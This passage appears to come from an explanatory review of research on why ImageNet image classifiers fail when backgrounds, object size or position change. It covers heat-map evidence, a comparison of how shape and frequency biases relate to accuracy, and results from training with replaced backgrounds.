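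There is good evidence that networks share such cues. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests classifiers on real photographs that contain a misleading feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. These features heavily influenced every tested model trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. Features found with one adversarially trained network also misled other networks, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from the training photographs.

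*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares how sensitive two very different models are to particular features and finds a correlation of 0.724. The paper concludes that the data probably matter much more than the details of training. At that correlation, one model's sensitivities account for about half of the variation in the other's, so differences like the one between A and B are still possible.

The inference that shared cues weaken the trend rests on a theorem about linear classifiers with two classes. The effect also appears limited, because clean accuracy still accounts for about 84% of the variation in accuracy with busier backgrounds on the probit scale. Differences in how much models rely on the background therefore can't be large enough to hide the trend.

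### What do heat maps show?

Li and colleagues examined photographs that a network classified correctly before editing and incorrectly afterwards. To find out why these predictions failed, they used LayerCAM, which colours an image according to how much each region contributes to the network's prediction. It combines the strength of the network's internal signals at each location with how strongly the prediction's score responds to them.

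The ordinary ResNet-50's heat maps often drifted from the animal to the background, especially when the animal was small. In one case, the network classified a night snake on a busy background as a spider web. The heat maps of the network trained on stylized images usually stayed on the animal, but even then it sometimes misclassified the animal, as when it labeled the small sea urchin an acorn.

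These heat maps can suggest explanations, but they are weak evidence for them. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the network's prediction, but not which features of that part mattered. The sea urchin's shape and texture are in the same place, so the map can't show which of them led to "acorn". Li and colleagues infer from the kind of mistake the network made, and from how it was trained, that it relied too much on shape.

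A drifting heat map may also be a result of the mistake. If a network answers "spider web", the evidence for that answer will be in the web-like background, whether the background caused the error or the network had already failed to recognise the snake. It would help to know how often the maps drift when the answer is right, but a few selected failures can't show that.

Different methods can also disagree. Nauen and colleagues measured how much a network focuses on the object with

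$$focus = \frac{importance(object)}{importance(image)} \div \frac{area(object)}{area(image)}$$

If a robin fills a third of the picture and receives half of the importance, the focus is 1.5. If importance is spread evenly over the picture, the focus is 1. Nauen and colleagues calculated the focus with three heat-map methods, and one of them, Grad-CAM, gave Swin transformers a focus below 1. That would mean Swin relies less on objects than on an average patch of background, even though it classifies most of the objects correctly. The researchers suspect the result comes from how Grad-CAM works with Swin's design.

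Changing the background and counting the mistakes is more direct than using heat maps. *Spurious Features Everywhere* likewise uses a test designed not to depend on heat maps being valid.

### Does one bias explain the failures?

The sea urchin example suggests that networks rely too much on shape, while earlier researchers blamed too much reliance on texture. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tests whether any single bias of this kind predicts how well a network performs on new images. It compares 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, so differences in architecture couldn't affect the results.

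Shape bias was measured with mixed pictures like the cat with elephant skin. Low-frequency bias was measured as the share of its accuracy a network keeps when a filter leaves only the broad patterns in an image, and high-frequency bias as the share it keeps when a filter leaves only the fine detail. A fourth measure, the critical bandwidth, is the range of pattern sizes at which added noise disrupts recognition. This range is wider in networks than in people.

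The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on four groups of tests. A dash means that the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

| Bias | ImageNet and similar photographs | Corrupted and unusually hard images | Drawings and other depictions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
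| Critical bandwidth | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |

No bias correlates with better results on all four groups. Networks with a stronger shape bias, which makes them more like people, tend to have lower clean accuracy. Some of the correlations depend on including the adversarially trained networks. Without them, shape bias does not correlate significantly with accuracy on corrupted and hard images.

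High-frequency bias comes closest to a general explanation, but its benefit levels off or reverses once a network has a little of it. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognises only about 9% of images from fine detail alone. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that generalisation is too complex for one bias to explain, though a combination of several might explain it better.

None of the study's tests moves or shrinks an object while keeping everything else the same, so it provides little direct evidence about attribute changes. The study does make it less likely that teaching networks to prefer shape over texture would solve the problem, as do the stylized-image network's results on ImageNet-E.

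### Replacing backgrounds during training

If reliance on backgrounds causes some of the failures, training that makes backgrounds less useful should reduce them. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues trained with randomly replaced backgrounds, which they call a repaired model, is one test of this. Its clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points and its average ImageNet-E accuracy by 1.3, while its mCE fell by 2.8. It also did better on four other tests:

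| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy (%), unusually hard photographs | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy (%), paintings, toys and other depictions | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | 27.5 | 29.4 |

The network improved on every test, including ImageNet itself. If relying on backgrounds caused no mistakes on ordinary photographs, making backgrounds less useful should have left ImageNet accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. The increase suggests either that relying on backgrounds does cause some of those mistakes, or that the altered photographs helped simply by adding variety.

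The results can't distinguish between these explanations. If the network had mainly stopped relying on backgrounds, its accuracy should have risen most on ImageNet-E's background edits, but the published average combines those edits with changes of size, position and rotation. Accuracy rose by one to three points on almost every test, including sketches, which looks more like a general improvement in the classifier.

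One pair of networks is also weak evidence. The 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy is much larger than the 0.1-point spread among the identically trained ResNet-50s, so it probably isn't due to chance. The improvement in mCE is less certain, because accuracy on some corruptions varies by several points between these identical training runs. It is surprising that new backgrounds for 8,781 photographs, less than 1% of the training set, would have such a large effect. A useful control would paste the same cut-out animals back onto their own backgrounds and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

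In a similar comparison, Nauen and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with objects pasted onto new backgrounds, averaging three runs for each result. Clean accuracy was 80.7% when each background came from the object's own class and 81.4% when it could come from any class. The cutting and pasting were the same in both cases, so the 0.7-point gain comes from the choice of backgrounds. It is about half of what Li and colleagues found, and the greater variety of backgrounds could still explain it.

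They also tested their networks on the pasted objects from *Corner Cases*. Two of the transformers, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, had gained no clean accuracy from the training, which makes them a good test of what clean accuracy can miss. These are the results for objects that fill 14% of the picture:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Centre, own background (%) | Corner, own background (%) | Centre, random background (%) | Corner, random background (%) |
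|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 80.1 | 62.8 | 58.2 | 37.1 | 34.3 |
| DeiT-S, new backgrounds and positions | 80.0 | 62.1 | 57.8 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| DeiT-B, ordinary | 81.9 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 39.0 | 37.2 |
| DeiT-B, new backgrounds and positions | 81.9 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 43.4 | 40.9 |

Both networks improve by about four points on random backgrounds while their clean accuracy stays the same. Some of DeiT-B's gain could come from adapting to pasted objects, because it also improves by two points or more on the objects' own backgrounds. DeiT-S doesn't improve on those pictures, even though they involve the same cutting and pasting. Its gain on random backgrounds therefore probably comes from relying less on the background, a change that its ImageNet score doesn't reflect.
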